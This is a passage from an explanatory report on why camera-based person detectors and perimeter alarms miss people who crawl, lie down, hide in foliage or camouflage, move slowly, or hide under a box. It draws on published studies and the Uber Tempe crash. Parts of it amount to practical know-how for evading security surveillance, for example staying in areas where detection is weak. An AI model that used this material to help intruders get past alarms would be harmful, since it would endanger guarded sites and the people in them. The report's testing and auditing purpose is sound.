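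This was not an experiment, though, because the researchers did not assign the pedestrians' postures. People who stand still in a street are often waiting at a kerb, perhaps in a group or behind a parked car. The researchers checked for size but did not compare leg positions among equally visible people. If standing people's legs were hidden 10 percentage points more often than walkers' legs, the 21-point effect of a hidden lower-body joint would alone account for about two of the 6.8 points.

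### Where larger models held up

Ono's swing scenes are 300 frames in which he filmed himself in fast motion and extreme postures. The four largest of the five YOLOv5 models scored about as well on these frames as on ordinary scenes, which is the best evidence against a general weakness in detecting people in unusual postures.

| Detector | AP, ordinary scenes | AP, swing scenes | Seconds per image on a Raspberry Pi 5 |
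|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 97.8 | 97.6 | 2.7 |
| YOLOv5l | 96.8 | 97.0 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.1 | 97.4 | 0.9 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.6 | 93.0 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 86.4 | 76.2 | 0.2 |
| EfficientDet-L0 | 78.0 | 73.3 | 0.13 |
| MobileNet-V1 | 68.8 | 45.9 | 0.07 |

All seven models were trained on COCO, which has relatively few people in low or horizontal positions. If this shortage alone caused the failures, the larger models should have failed too. They may have had more capacity than the smaller ones to learn, from the same photographs, to recognize a face, a shoe or a hand in almost any arrangement.

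As the last column shows, the four models that coped with odd postures needed between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per image on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer similar in power to what a low-cost camera might contain. MobileNet-V1 was fast enough for live video but lost a third of its AP. This problem mainly affects small detectors that run inside the camera, because a site that sends its video to a graphics processor doesn't have to choose between speed and accuracy.

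AP may also make the larger models look safer than they would be in use, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on how high they are. Suppose a detector gives Ono a score of 0.9 when he stands and 0.2 when he is bent double, and nothing in the background scores above 0.1. The AP is perfect in both cases, but a camera with a threshold of 0.45 would miss him when he is bent double. Ono's threshold was only 0.01, so his test shows that the larger networks still ranked him above the background. The street study shows how many correct boxes a realistic threshold can discard.

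A bigger network does not necessarily solve the problem. In the street study, the gap between people with legs together and others was slightly wider for the large YOLOv12-X than for the small version, at 12.1 points against 11.4 with a threshold of 0.25. The larger models' success with Ono is a good reason to doubt that unusual postures always defeat detectors, but one man's movements are not enough to estimate how often they do.

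### Weightless, upside down and on a trampoline

The nearest thing to a test of newer detectors on inverted people is *AstroPIE-53*, a study of astronauts. Käs, Flaig and colleagues (2026) drew boxes around astronauts in about 20,500 frames from 53 public videos and ran three current detectors on them without retraining. On astronauts without spacesuits, YOLO26 scored an AP of 84.4, RF-DETR 85.8 and Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary model, 86.9. People float at many angles in a space station, so these scores suggest that current detectors tolerate a good deal of tilting.

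The support is weak, because astronauts without suits appear in only ten videos, and the labels record whether a person faces the camera but not whether the person is upside down. Spacesuits had a far larger effect. For astronauts in suits, AP was about 15 for YOLO26, 17 for RF-DETR and 46 to 47 for Grounding DINO. A suit covers the face and hands and changes the body's outline. Astronauts in suits were often outdoors, far away and in poor contrast. The researchers warn that these conditions overlap and that their results are associations.

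One of their results shows why the warning matters for the street study too. All three detectors did better on partly hidden astronauts than on fully visible ones, with AP rising from 14.0 to 27.9 for RF-DETR. Hiding part of a person can't really help a detector, and Käs and colleagues suggest that the frames with hidden astronauts happened to be easier in other ways, such as distance and contrast. When a study doesn't control who stands where, such differences can reverse the result of a comparison.

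Gymnasts are often upside down, but research on them mostly concerns locating joints, which usually begins after a detector has drawn a box around the person. *Human Pose Estimation in Trampoline Gymnastics* (2026) describes current methods as unreliable on the sport's extreme movements, because limbs hide one another and fast turns blur the image. A program that misplaces a gymnast's joints may still have detected the gymnast, so this is only indirect evidence about missed people.

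Some direct evidence indicates that engineers can improve detection of rotated people, and that the usual benchmark does not reflect the improvement. Cao (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Body Estimation in Pixels, World Space and Scenes*, retrained the detector YOLO11m on labels from a larger model. The retrained version had better recall for people who were rotated, crowded together or in low light, but lost 2.8 points of AP on people in COCO. A buyer comparing the two by COCO score would choose the original, which misses more rotated people.

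Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, fail in a different way. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-3, an open model from Google, correctly labelled an upright portrait of an elderly man but labelled it a proboscis monkey when it was rotated by 90 degrees and a gorilla at 180 degrees. An alarm rule that responds only to people would then ignore him. This single example does not show how often such errors occur.

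The wording of the prompt can also cause a multimodal LLM to miss a person in a way that looks like a posture failure. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) tested one on very coarse thermal video, 32 by 24 pixels, from a laboratory and an occupied home. The model did not flag people who were already on the floor when the clip began, including someone who lay there for about twenty minutes. The paper attributes this to the prompt, which asked whether someone had collapsed. No one collapsed during the clip, so the model's answer was correct even though someone was on the floor. A test of such a model on crawling intruders would have to vary the prompt as well as the posture.

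### People against machines on unusual poses

Scharre wrote that a human would easily have seen through the Marines' tricks. No published experiment seems to have tested this by giving people and detectors the same images of someone crawling. The closest comparison uses images of objects. It grew out of earlier work on how badly image networks handle unusual viewpoints.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, placed 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects at random angles and positions in front of a virtual camera. Inception-v3, a leading network of its day, labelled a typical object correctly in only about 3% of these poses. This figure overstates the problem, because random placement includes upended school buses and objects that are too close or far away. More worryingly, turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly labelled pose could produce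 an error. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 75.5% also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on COCO. None of the 30 objects was a person, and the networks are now very old.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, added human observers. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds, upright and rotated, and had 24 people and a dozen models choose between two names for each image. One name was correct and the other came from the predictions of another network, EfficientNet.

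| Who or what chose the name | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, image shown for 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, image shown for 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The networks did slightly better than people on upright objects and far worse on rotated ones. Their 67.1% on rotated objects is a poor result, because guessing between two names scores 50%. A system that recognized about a third of the rotated objects and guessed on the rest would score about the same.

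The choice of images somewhat exaggerates the gap between people and networks. Nearly half of the rotated images were chosen because EfficientNet had mislabelled them, and networks tend to make the same mistakes. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the five networks averaged 80%, while people were still close to 100%.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an important exception because it shows that machines can handle rotated objects. All the vision-language models in the test are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Ollikka and colleagues also found that neither training on billions of images nor using a different type of network was enough by itself for the five image networks to handle rotated objects.

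Turning a photograph on its side leaves the outline of the body intact, and software can produce unlimited training examples of this kind by rotating existing pictures. A person who crawls toward the camera is rotated in depth and presents a new outline, with the head in front and the legs hidden behind it, which software cannot create by turning a photograph. In earlier tests cited by Ollikka and colleagues, networks trained on rotated pictures handled turned photographs well but still struggled with objects rotated in depth. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) concludes that such artificial variation of the training images is no easy fix, and that collecting enough real photographs of unusual poses would be difficult.

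With no time limit, the human observers took about two seconds on average and made almost no errors. When a flickering pattern replaced the image after 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the image networks. The networks can't use extra time because they perform the same amount of computation on every image. A guard glancing across a wall of screens is somewhere between these conditions, and probably has worse images than the laboratory observers, who saw one large, clean picture at a time and knew it contained an object.

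Even when people were as inaccurate as the networks, they made different mistakes. The networks tended to fail on the same images, while people's errors were less predictable. For example, all five networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, presumably because of its thin legs, while most people recognized it from its overall structure. If person detectors also share errors, a second, similar detector would catch fewer of the first one's misses than its accuracy suggests, and a human check would catch more. But in many alarm systems an operator sees the picture only after the software raises an alarm, so human skill with unusual poses doesn't help when the software misses someone.

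## Field recordings and an accident: foliage, boxes and carried objects

Researchers who render workers on a virtual building site can change the workers' posture while keeping almost everything else the same. Outdoors, someone who falls over usually lands in grass, so an unusual posture and a half-hidden body occur together. Field recordings are therefore weaker evidence than experiments about why a detector misses someone, but they include real weeds, wind and deep shade.

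### Falling down in an orchard

Some of the most useful recordings of people among plants come from *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017). To help driverless tractors detect farm workers, the team at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) drove a tractor through an orange grove in Florida and a pickup truck through an apple orchard in Pennsylvania, with cameras on the vehicles' roofs. The NREC dataset contains 76,662 labelled images with a person and 19,262 without.

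These numbers make the dataset look more varied than it is, because the images come from a little over eight hours of video and show only eleven people. But the team put all the videos of each person in a given outfit in either the training set or the test set, a stricter separation than the one-second gaps in the LiDAR study.

The researchers sorted the images by posture, counting falling, lying on the ground and standing on a ladder as "unusual" and everything else, including crouching, as "typical". For safety, they used a mannequin for all the falling and lying images, so those scores measure how well a detector finds a mannequin. They also graded each image by how much of the person was visible rather than hidden by branches or weeds or cut off by the edge of the picture.

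They scored four detectors by average detection rate, which is recall averaged over several thresholds and five minimum overlaps (IoU 0.3 to 0.7). The thresholds allowed between one false box in ten images and one in a thousand. Even the strictest threshold would produce a false box about every two minutes of video. That might be acceptable for a tractor that checks several frames before braking, but a guard with fifty cameras would get about 25 false boxes a minute.

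| Detector | Typical poses | Unusual poses | Over 70% visible | 30–70% visible | Under 30% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFC (the team's own) | 62.7 | 41.1 | 67.3 | 47.2 | 16.8 |
| MS-CNN | 59.5 | 19.1 | 60.7 | 40.9 | 7.3 |
| RPN+BF | 48.8 | 14.0 | 52.1 | 31.8 | 9.9 |
| DetectNet | 10.2 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 6.1 | 0.3 |

RPN+BF led a well-known benchmark of city pedestrians at the time, but its score was 71% lower on unusual poses than on typical ones. MFC's score dropped by only 34%. Partial occlusion affected the detectors more evenly, lowering the four scores by between 30% and 42%. This suggests that a better design can recover much of the performance lost to unusual poses, while leaves in front of a person lower all detectors' scores to a similar degree.

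Why MFC did better is less clear. Pezzementi and colleagues credit its templates, a set of 25 standard box shapes, including five they added for unusual poses. But RPN+BF had the same 25 templates and still scored 14.0, so the shapes can't be the whole explanation. MFC also uses a large area around each candidate, a feature the researchers added to help detect small, distant figures.

The training images also affected how well MFC detected people in unusual poses. It scored 13.0 on these poses when trained only on orange images and 37.6 when trained only on apple images, although its overall scores were similar (46.6 and 47.2). Having more examples may explain part of the difference, since unusual poses make up about one in six of the apple images and one in seventeen of the orange images. But most of the unusual test images probably come from the apple orchard too, so the apple version also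 had the advantage of familiar surroundings.

Adding photographs of city pedestrians to the training set did not help. MFC's score on unusual poses fell slightly, from 41.1 to 38.1.

The published scores don't separate the effects of posture and foliage. The mannequins on the ground lay among grass and weeds, which were taller in the orange grove, so the lower scores on unusual poses are partly due to occlusion. The dataset is public and its labels allow a comparison of lying and standing figures that are equally visible, so anyone could check how much occlusion contributes.

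When less than 30% of a person was visible, even MFC scored only 16.8. Pezzementi and colleagues note that people also struggle with many of these images unless they can see the frames before and after. This qualifies Scharre's remark that a human would have seen through the Marines' tricks, because those extra frames are available to someone watching live video but not to someone who gets a single still from an alarm.

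### Looking for people under trees

Detecting people from a drone over a forest is harder than from a tractor in an orchard, because the leaves may cover a person completely. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) concludes that detectors using colour images rarely find someone who is still or partly hidden, and that good benchmark scores do not carry over to real searches. It describes two such searches.

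In one of them, researchers applied two kinds of software to 18,759 frames from the search for a missing woman. The first was a detector trained on HERIDAL, a set of aerial images from mountain search exercises. The second was an anomaly detector, which flags anything that differs from its surroundings. Neither produced a useful lead, but that proves little by itself because the woman may not have been in any of the frames. More worryingly, the person detector missed members of the search team, who had no reason to hide, and drew boxes around bushes, rocks and branches.

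The other case was a police search over forest. Anomaly detectors reached a precision below 3.5% on the images, or at least 27 false boxes for every correct one. A YOLOv12 model also failed.

Software can sometimes remove foliage from drone images by combining many photographs into one view of the forest floor, because gaps in the canopy reveal different patches of ground as the drone moves. *Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging* (2026) does this with ordinary colour photographs. The researchers then ran a YOLO11 detector trained on COCO over the reconstructed ground at a threshold of 0.01, and used a second network to discard candidates that looked like empty forest floor. This produced 34 correct boxes, 18 false ones and an AP of 80.5. An earlier method that combines thermal images in a similar way produced 52 correct boxes, 2 false ones and an AP of 92.2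 on scenes from the same dataset.

The AP of 80.5 excludes anyone the reconstruction did not at least partly reveal. In three of the scenes, some people stayed covered, and no detector or threshold would have found them. The figure is therefore too optimistic for a search leader who wants to know how many of all the people on the ground the system finds.

Foliage also limited LiDAR in *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026), where a ground-based scanner penetrated the vegetation too little to be of much use for detecting objects behind it.

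### Matching the background

"Camouflage" can mean two things that affect a detector differently. Cut branches, like those the Marine carried, block part of the camera's view of the body. A suit in the colours of the background leaves the whole body in view but weakens the edges around it. A better detector might still find the person in the suit, because the image still contains faint information about them.

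Few test sets separate the two for people. *CAMotion* (2026) lists the main collections of camouflaged objects, which mostly show animals. The smallest contains 76 images its creators found by searching the web for "camouflaged animal". CAMO++ includes humans as well as more than 90 animal species, but only 2,700 of its 5,500 images show anything camouflaged. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) has separate test images for foliage (93) and netting (141), but the objects are military vehicles.

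Scores on such collections can also be misleading if every image contains something hidden, because software that always marks something is never penalized for a false alarm. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026) addresses this with a set of 16,245 images that includes 3,050 empty scenes and 4,195 images of objects without camouflage. This mix is closer to what a security camera records, which is almost entirely empty scenes.

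The most direct evidence on camouflaged people comes from a Dutch study, *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed the same pictures to a small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, and to six observers, two of whom were co-authors. Armies test camouflage by timing how long people take to find someone, which is slow and expensive, and the researchers wanted to know whether a detector's confidence score could replace those tests.

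The researchers pasted a man into photographs of Dutch dunes and of Amsterdam, always in the same pose, and varied his position and the colours and pattern of his suit. They measured search time by having observers press a key as soon as they found him. The observers then looked away from him and moved their gaze gradually closer until they could recognize him out of the corner of an eye. The distance between their gaze and the man at that point measures his conspicuity, because a conspicuous person is recognizable even when the observer is looking elsewhere.

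The detector and the observers largely agreed on 64 of these composite images. The detector's confidence scores were higher when search times were shorter (a rank correlation of −0.65, where −1 or 1 would be perfect) and when conspicuity was greater (0.76). The detector and the observers both did worse when the suit matched the background. The detector's average score was 0.63 for matching colours and 0.77 for the others. In the dunes, the observers took 883 milliseconds to find the man in matching colours and 671 in the others. In Amsterdam, the difference was smaller (935 and 860 milliseconds).

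Size is a confound here too, so some of this agreement may have little to do with clothing. The researchers drew the man smaller when he was supposed to be further away, which makes him harder for both people and software to find. Calculating the correlation among figures of equal size would show how much of the agreement comes from the suits.

The detector's results differed most clearly from the observers' for one high-contrast pattern that broke up the outline of the body. The detector usually scored the man higher when he was close and therefore large, but in this suit he was harder for it to detect close up than far away. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the pattern made an arm or another body part seem to be missing, and that the detector needs most of a body to be visible, while people can recognize someone from a few parts. Patterned suits in general did not significantly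 affect the observers' search times, although they made the man somewhat less conspicuous.

The second test used 59 seconds of real footage of one person walking through a forest in a Dutch army woodland suit and a helmet. Even though the detector was a small and rather old model, it found him in the vast majority of the 950 frames despite the camouflage. His posture and the trees mattered more. Kneeling and partly hiding behind a tree affected detection significantly, and the detector missed him when he squatted.

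In their first experiment, the researchers set the threshold at 0.0001, far below what a working alarm would use. If they kept that setting for the film, the detector would have missed the squatting soldier at any practical threshold.

The observers then searched for the soldier in 14 frames from the film. This time the detector's scores did not correlate significantly with search time (−0.30), though they still correlated with conspicuity (0.58). The researchers point out that the observers found him within about three quarters of a second in every frame, so search times varied little. The detector's scores for these frames ranged from 0.26 to 0.97, so it did not miss him completely in any of them. Nobody measured how long observers would take to find the squatting soldier, but they would probably have found him quickly too.

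### Hidden, but not hiding

The people in these recordings were not trying to avoid detection. The orchard volunteers followed a list of poses, and a lost hiker generally wants the drone to find him. The Dutch soldier went partly behind a tree, but being detected had no consequences.

Zhou, Czeresnia Etinger and colleagues (2020), in *Gun Source and Muzzle Head Detection*, searched video of armed conflict and shootings for visible gunfire and found 15 usable clips. They ran a then-standard detector on the clips, and it found the shooter 30.4% of the time. They attribute the misses to low resolution, obstructions and shooters who lay flat on the ground, a posture they describe as extremely sparse in training data.

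The 30.4% figure is weak evidence. No whole number of successes out of 15 gives that percentage, but 7 out of 23 does, so the researchers presumably counted several shooters or shots in some clips. Only two of the 15 clips show someone lying down. Many of the shooters were behind barriers, but they were probably taking cover from people rather than from a detector.

Field data usually gives an average miss rate, but someone who wants to avoid detection looks for the places where the detector works worst. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people in eight parts of a site and 80% in the other two. If people are spread evenly across the site, it misses 20% of them, but someone who knows about the two weak areas and stays in them has an 80% chance of being missed. Such variation is realistic, since Van der Burg and colleagues found that the same man in the same suit could be highly visible in one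 place and invisible to the detector in another.

An average can also make an intruder's task look easier than it is. An intruder may not know where detection is weak, and he has to cross the areas where it is better. A volunteer photographed lying still in the weeds doesn't have to cross the site. Field recordings can identify conditions in which detection is poor, but a site's miss rate against intruders could be higher or lower than the rate in the recordings.

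### A bicycle in the road

A carried object can interfere with detection even when most of the person is in plain view. For *Expecting the Unexpected*, Huang and Ramanan (2017) built the Precarious Pedestrian dataset, a set of 951 pictures of people in unusual and dangerous situations on roads. They searched Google and Baidu for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider", and added some images from an existing set. The dataset includes children running into the road, people tripping, people with bicycles or umbrellas, and people looking at their phones as they cross. It has far more cyclists and motorcyclists than Caltech, a standard set of street scenes.

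The dataset was an early attempt to test and retrain detectors on rare pedestrians, but it can't show how much a carried object affects detection. This is because it mixes pictures of umbrellas with pictures of falls and motorcycles, and has no matching pictures of the same people without the objects.

Huang and Ramanan opened their paper with a remark by the chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. He said that no software designer could ever anticipate everything an autonomous car might encounter. A year later, the NTSB was investigating a death that illustrated his point.

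On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car carried radar, LiDAR and cameras. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, or as "other" if unknown. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of the labels the software gave her.

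| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
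| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. The software tracked her until the crash but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

The label mattered because the software used it to predict where an object would go. Each prediction combined the object's positions so far with a goal typical of its category, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. A single position doesn't show speed or direction, so after each change the software usually treated a woman walking across the road as stationary.

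Suppose an object is six metres to the left of the car's path, then five metres, then four. If the software treats all three positions as one object, that object is moving steadily sideways and will reach the car's path in four more steps. If the label changes each time, the software records three objects, each detected only once, and none appears to be moving.

When a label lasted long enough, the software did predict movement, but in the wrong direction. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane and pass beside the car. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

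Even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one would cross only by measuring their movement, which required their label to stay the same. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The car was still travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

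The car had time to stop. Based on the positions and speeds in the NTSB's timeline, it was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the crash. Braking within Uber's limits on force and smoothness would have stopped it in about 42 metres, ignoring any system delay. If the software had correctly predicted her path at that moment, the car might have had just enough room to stop. If it had done so when the radar first detected her, there would have been plenty.

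The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. By Uber's own account to investigators, the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

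The crash is good evidence of what unstable labels can do, because the software's records show each step. It is weaker evidence about carried objects, because we can't compare it with a case where someone crossed the same road without a bicycle. Still, the bicycle may well explain why the software chose "vehicle" and "bicycle". The labels also came from radar and LiDAR, so we can't infer from them how a camera-based detector would have done.

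### What a box changes

In Tempe, the sensors recorded a person, but the software mislabelled her. When someone is completely under a cardboard box, no human feature is visible, so "cardboard box" is the right label. If engineers trained the detector to label boxes as people, it would raise an alarm whenever a box was delivered.

The outcome therefore depends on how the rest of the system handles an object not labelled as a person. An alarm limited to the "person" label will ignore the box. If the system responds to any unexplained moving object, hiding in the box may be no better than walking in plain view, and perhaps worse, since a guard who checks the picture will see a box moving by itself.

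A category for unknown objects is not enough for this. Uber's software had one and used it repeatedly in the last few seconds, but treated everything in that category as stationary. A security system with the same rule could label a moving box as "other" in every frame and never detect that it was getting closer. The system would need to keep an object's history whatever its label, and alert someone to unexplained movement.

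The number of nuisance alarms this would cause depends on the site. In a warehouse, boxes move all day on trolleys and forklifts, so the software would have to recognize the trolley or the worker pushing it before it could classify a movement as unexplained. Boxes rarely move across an empty strip of ground beside a fence, but windblown rubbish and animals do, and a guard would have to check those alarms too.

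A box that leaves the feet or lower legs visible is different because part of the person is still in view. The closest comparison is the orchard images with less than 30% of a person visible, on which the best score was 16.8. Nobody has reported whether the Marines' feet were visible.

None of the orchard, forest, camouflage or traffic studies tested a person under a box, and the Marines' story includes only one attempt, so this analysis rests on how such systems work rather than on measured miss rates. A site could test this cheaply by sending a person across a camera's view, first in plain sight and then under a box, and then pulling an empty box along the same route. If the system reacted only to the person in plain sight, it would be relying entirely on human features. If it also reacted to both boxes, it would be responding to unexplained movement.

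## Slow movement and alarms that build up over many frames

Software has to compare frames to tell that a cardboard box is moving. Some ways of comparing frames are sensitive to speed, but a detector that examines each frame separately does not measure speed. If someone crosses a yard at half the usual pace, such a detector gets twice as many pictures of him, showing the same views with less motion blur. Moving slowly should therefore make him easier to detect, unless another part of the system responds to change.

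Many systems include a step that detects motion. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* (Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems that watch an outdoor site and raise an alarm when somebody enters. It describes three ways to detect motion. Optical flow estimates how far each patch of brightness has shifted between frames, but it needs a lot of computation and is sensitive to noise. Temporal differencing subtracts each frame from the next, which takes little computation but can leave holes in the middle of a moving object. Background subtraction compares each frame with a stored picture of the scene, and most of the older systems in the survey use it.

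### A background that keeps updating

The stored picture has to change, because the sun rises and clouds pass. The simplest textbook method is a running average:

B_t = (1 − α) B_{t−1} + α I_t

Here I_t is the brightness of a pixel in the current frame, B_t is the stored background value for that pixel, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The software marks a pixel as changed if I_t differs from B_{t−1} by more than a set amount, then groups neighbouring changed pixels into a blob.

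Suppose a pixel shows a grey road with a brightness of 100, and a car with a brightness of 200 parks there. With α at 0.1, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, the difference between the frame and the background is 100 at first, then 90, then 81. After 20 updates it is about 12, and the software treats the car as part of the road. When the car drives away, the pixel returns to 100 but the stored background value is about 188, so the software reports a change where there is only bare road.

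More elaborate methods also store how much each pixel normally varies, so that a pixel in a waving bush has to differ more than one on a wall before it counts as a change. They still adapt over time, because almost all gradual change outdoors is harmless. A background that adapts too slowly causes nuisance alarms every dawn, while one that adapts too quickly absorbs objects that matter.

A slowly moving person is harder to separate from the background because consecutive frames differ less and each part of the image he covers stays much the same for longer, which gives the background model time to adapt to him. The first problem affects temporal differencing most directly, since it compares each frame only with the one before.

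A slowly moving person still differs from a gradual change in light such as dawn, because dawn brightens the whole picture while a person changes only a small region. When someone in a blue jacket passes in front of grass, the pixels turn from green to blue however slowly the person moves. Engineers can also keep a second background model that adapts much more slowly, so an object that has blended into the first still stands out against the second. Slow movement is hard for a simple background model to detect, but it doesn't make a person invisible to motion detection in general.

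How a system defines an intrusion can matter as much as its background model. Lohani and colleagues' formal definition requires an unauthorized object to be inside the protected area and in motion. Under that definition, someone who stops moving does not count as an intrusion until he moves again. A system that follows it would ignore a motionless person by design, even with a better detector.

These conclusions are inferred from how the software works, so they predict the direction of the effect but not its size. In their experiment, Lohani and colleagues compared intruders by distance from the camera rather than by speed.

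### From detections to an alarm

A tracker links the boxes or blobs in successive frames into a path. It typically predicts where each object will be in the next frame, matches new detections to those predictions, and keeps the path open through a short gap. If a rule requires someone to stay in an area for some time before the alarm sounds, losing the track restarts the timer. Uber's test car had a related fault. It discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

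Alarm rules then determine which tracks trigger an alarm. Some systems in the survey raise an alarm as soon as an intruder is inside the boundary, while others also require movement towards a target. Operators may want to let people leave an area but not enter it. Installers usually tune the thresholds by hand, and manufacturers keep much of their filtering confidential. Two sites with the same detector can therefore have quite different miss rates, and a published score for the detector alone may not predict the miss rate at either site.

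One common filter learns how large a person should appear at each point in the picture and discards anything smaller. If an installer calibrated it only on people walking upright, it could discard a correct detection of someone on the ground. Site operators can check for this by including low postures when they calibrate the filter.

Many alarm rules also require more than one detection, mainly to reduce nuisance alarms. If a detector draws a false box in 1% of frames, at random, the probability that any given frame and the next both contain one is only 1 in 10,000. How many more people such a rule misses depends on how misses in different frames are related.

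### When thirty frames count as one

Suppose a detector has a 10% chance of detecting a person in any one frame. The chance that it misses him in all of 30 independent frames is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so it has about a 96% chance of detecting him at least once. If the alarm needs detections in two consecutive frames, the chance that it goes off during those 30 frames is only about 23%.

Both figures assume that the chance of detection in each frame is independent of the other frames. But if a detector misses someone because its training data included nobody rolling on the ground, it will probably miss him in the next frame for the same reason. The 10% may then be an average of approaches that the detector nearly always catches and approaches that it nearly always misses.

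| How the misses are related | Chance of at least one detection in 30 frames |
|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 96% |
| Half of all approaches have a 19% chance per frame and half have a 1% chance | 63% |
| The person holds three postures for ten frames each, and all ten frames give the same result | 27% |
| The detector finds one approach in ten in every frame and the rest in none | 10% |

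The average chance per frame is 10% in every row, so a test that reports only the share of frames with a detection can't be used to distinguish these cases. In the last row, requiring two consecutive detections makes no difference, because the detections come in an unbroken run.

Correlation between frames also weakens the argument that slow movement helps a detector that examines each frame separately. Doubling the number of frames to 60 raises the figure in the first row from 96% to 99.8%, but the figure in the last row stays at 10% because the extra frames only repeat the same failure. The figure in the third row also stays at 27% if the person holds each posture for twice as long.

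Real approaches probably fall between the extremes. The camera sees the front, side and back of a person who is rolling, and one of these views may resemble something in the training set. Someone moving behind branches may pass a gap that exposes them. A site can count how many whole approaches set off an alarm instead of guessing at the correlation.

### Two systems and a crawling intruder

Lohani and colleagues tested two complete systems on footage of people approaching a fence, and their results appear to include correlated misses. The first system, by Nayak and colleagues, runs the detector YOLOv2 on each frame and links the boxes with a tracker. It had trouble early in many of the approaches. The researchers watched these and saw intruders crawling, rolling or dragging themselves along the ground. The system detected them once they stood up.

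This matches the pattern expected from the last rows of the table: repeated misses while the posture stays the same and a detection when it changes. YOLOv2 examines each frame separately, so slow movement can't directly explain its misses. But a crawling person also covers fewer pixels, so posture and size may both have contributed, as they did in the controlled experiments on posture.

The same system also had less systematic misses, often losing a person from one frame to the next and then finding him again. These misses are closer to the independent ones in the 96% calculation, and combining frames corrects them well. A single average for both kinds of miss would hide this difference.

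The researchers blame the training set, VOC2012, which they say contains only standing people. In fact, it also contains people sitting and riding horses and bicycles. The training set is still a plausible cause, because someone rolling towards a fence looks little like any of these people.

False alarms can also be correlated from frame to frame. On one of the two cameras, the first system repeatedly mistook an upright signboard for an intruder. A rule that waits for several detections would filter out a bird that crosses the picture, but not a signboard that the system mistakes for a person in frame after frame.

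The second system, by Lohani and colleagues themselves, has no category for people. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a short stretch of video and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it only on footage without intruders, so it should reconstruct grass and fencing well and anything unfamiliar badly. A large reconstruction error counts as a possible intrusion. The network has 60,889 trainable parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

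The autoencoder system was better than the YOLO system at raising an alarm soon after an intruder appeared. But at first it also had trouble with people who were not upright, people who resembled the background, and flickering light. The trouble with posture is somewhat surprising, because the system never learned what a standing person looks like. A body near the ground may change too few pixels to cause a large error. Crawling is also usually slow, and the network processes several frames together, so the test can't separate the effect of speed from those of posture and size.

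This system also offers the nearest thing to direct evidence of software adapting to an intruder. It updates its alarm threshold after every frame, using recent reconstruction errors. The researchers report that it adapted quickly and flagged only a few frames of each intrusion, even though the person was still there. That does little harm if the first alarm reaches a guard, but it would matter more if the system never raised that alarm, because it could then adapt to someone it had not yet reported.

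Lohani and colleagues judged the causes by watching the footage and do not say how many crawling or rolling intruders each system missed. They trained and tested the autoencoder on the same two camera views, so its results may not carry over to a new site. YOLOv2 is an old detector, so its misses show how failures can repeat across frames but not how often a current system would fail.

### What i-LIDS tested

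The footage came from i-LIDS, the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems, which the British government created to test complete video alarm systems. The Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes six scenarios, including abandoned bags, parked vehicles and people tracked across several cameras. The one most relevant to guarded sites is the "sterile zone", a strip between two security fences where nobody should be.

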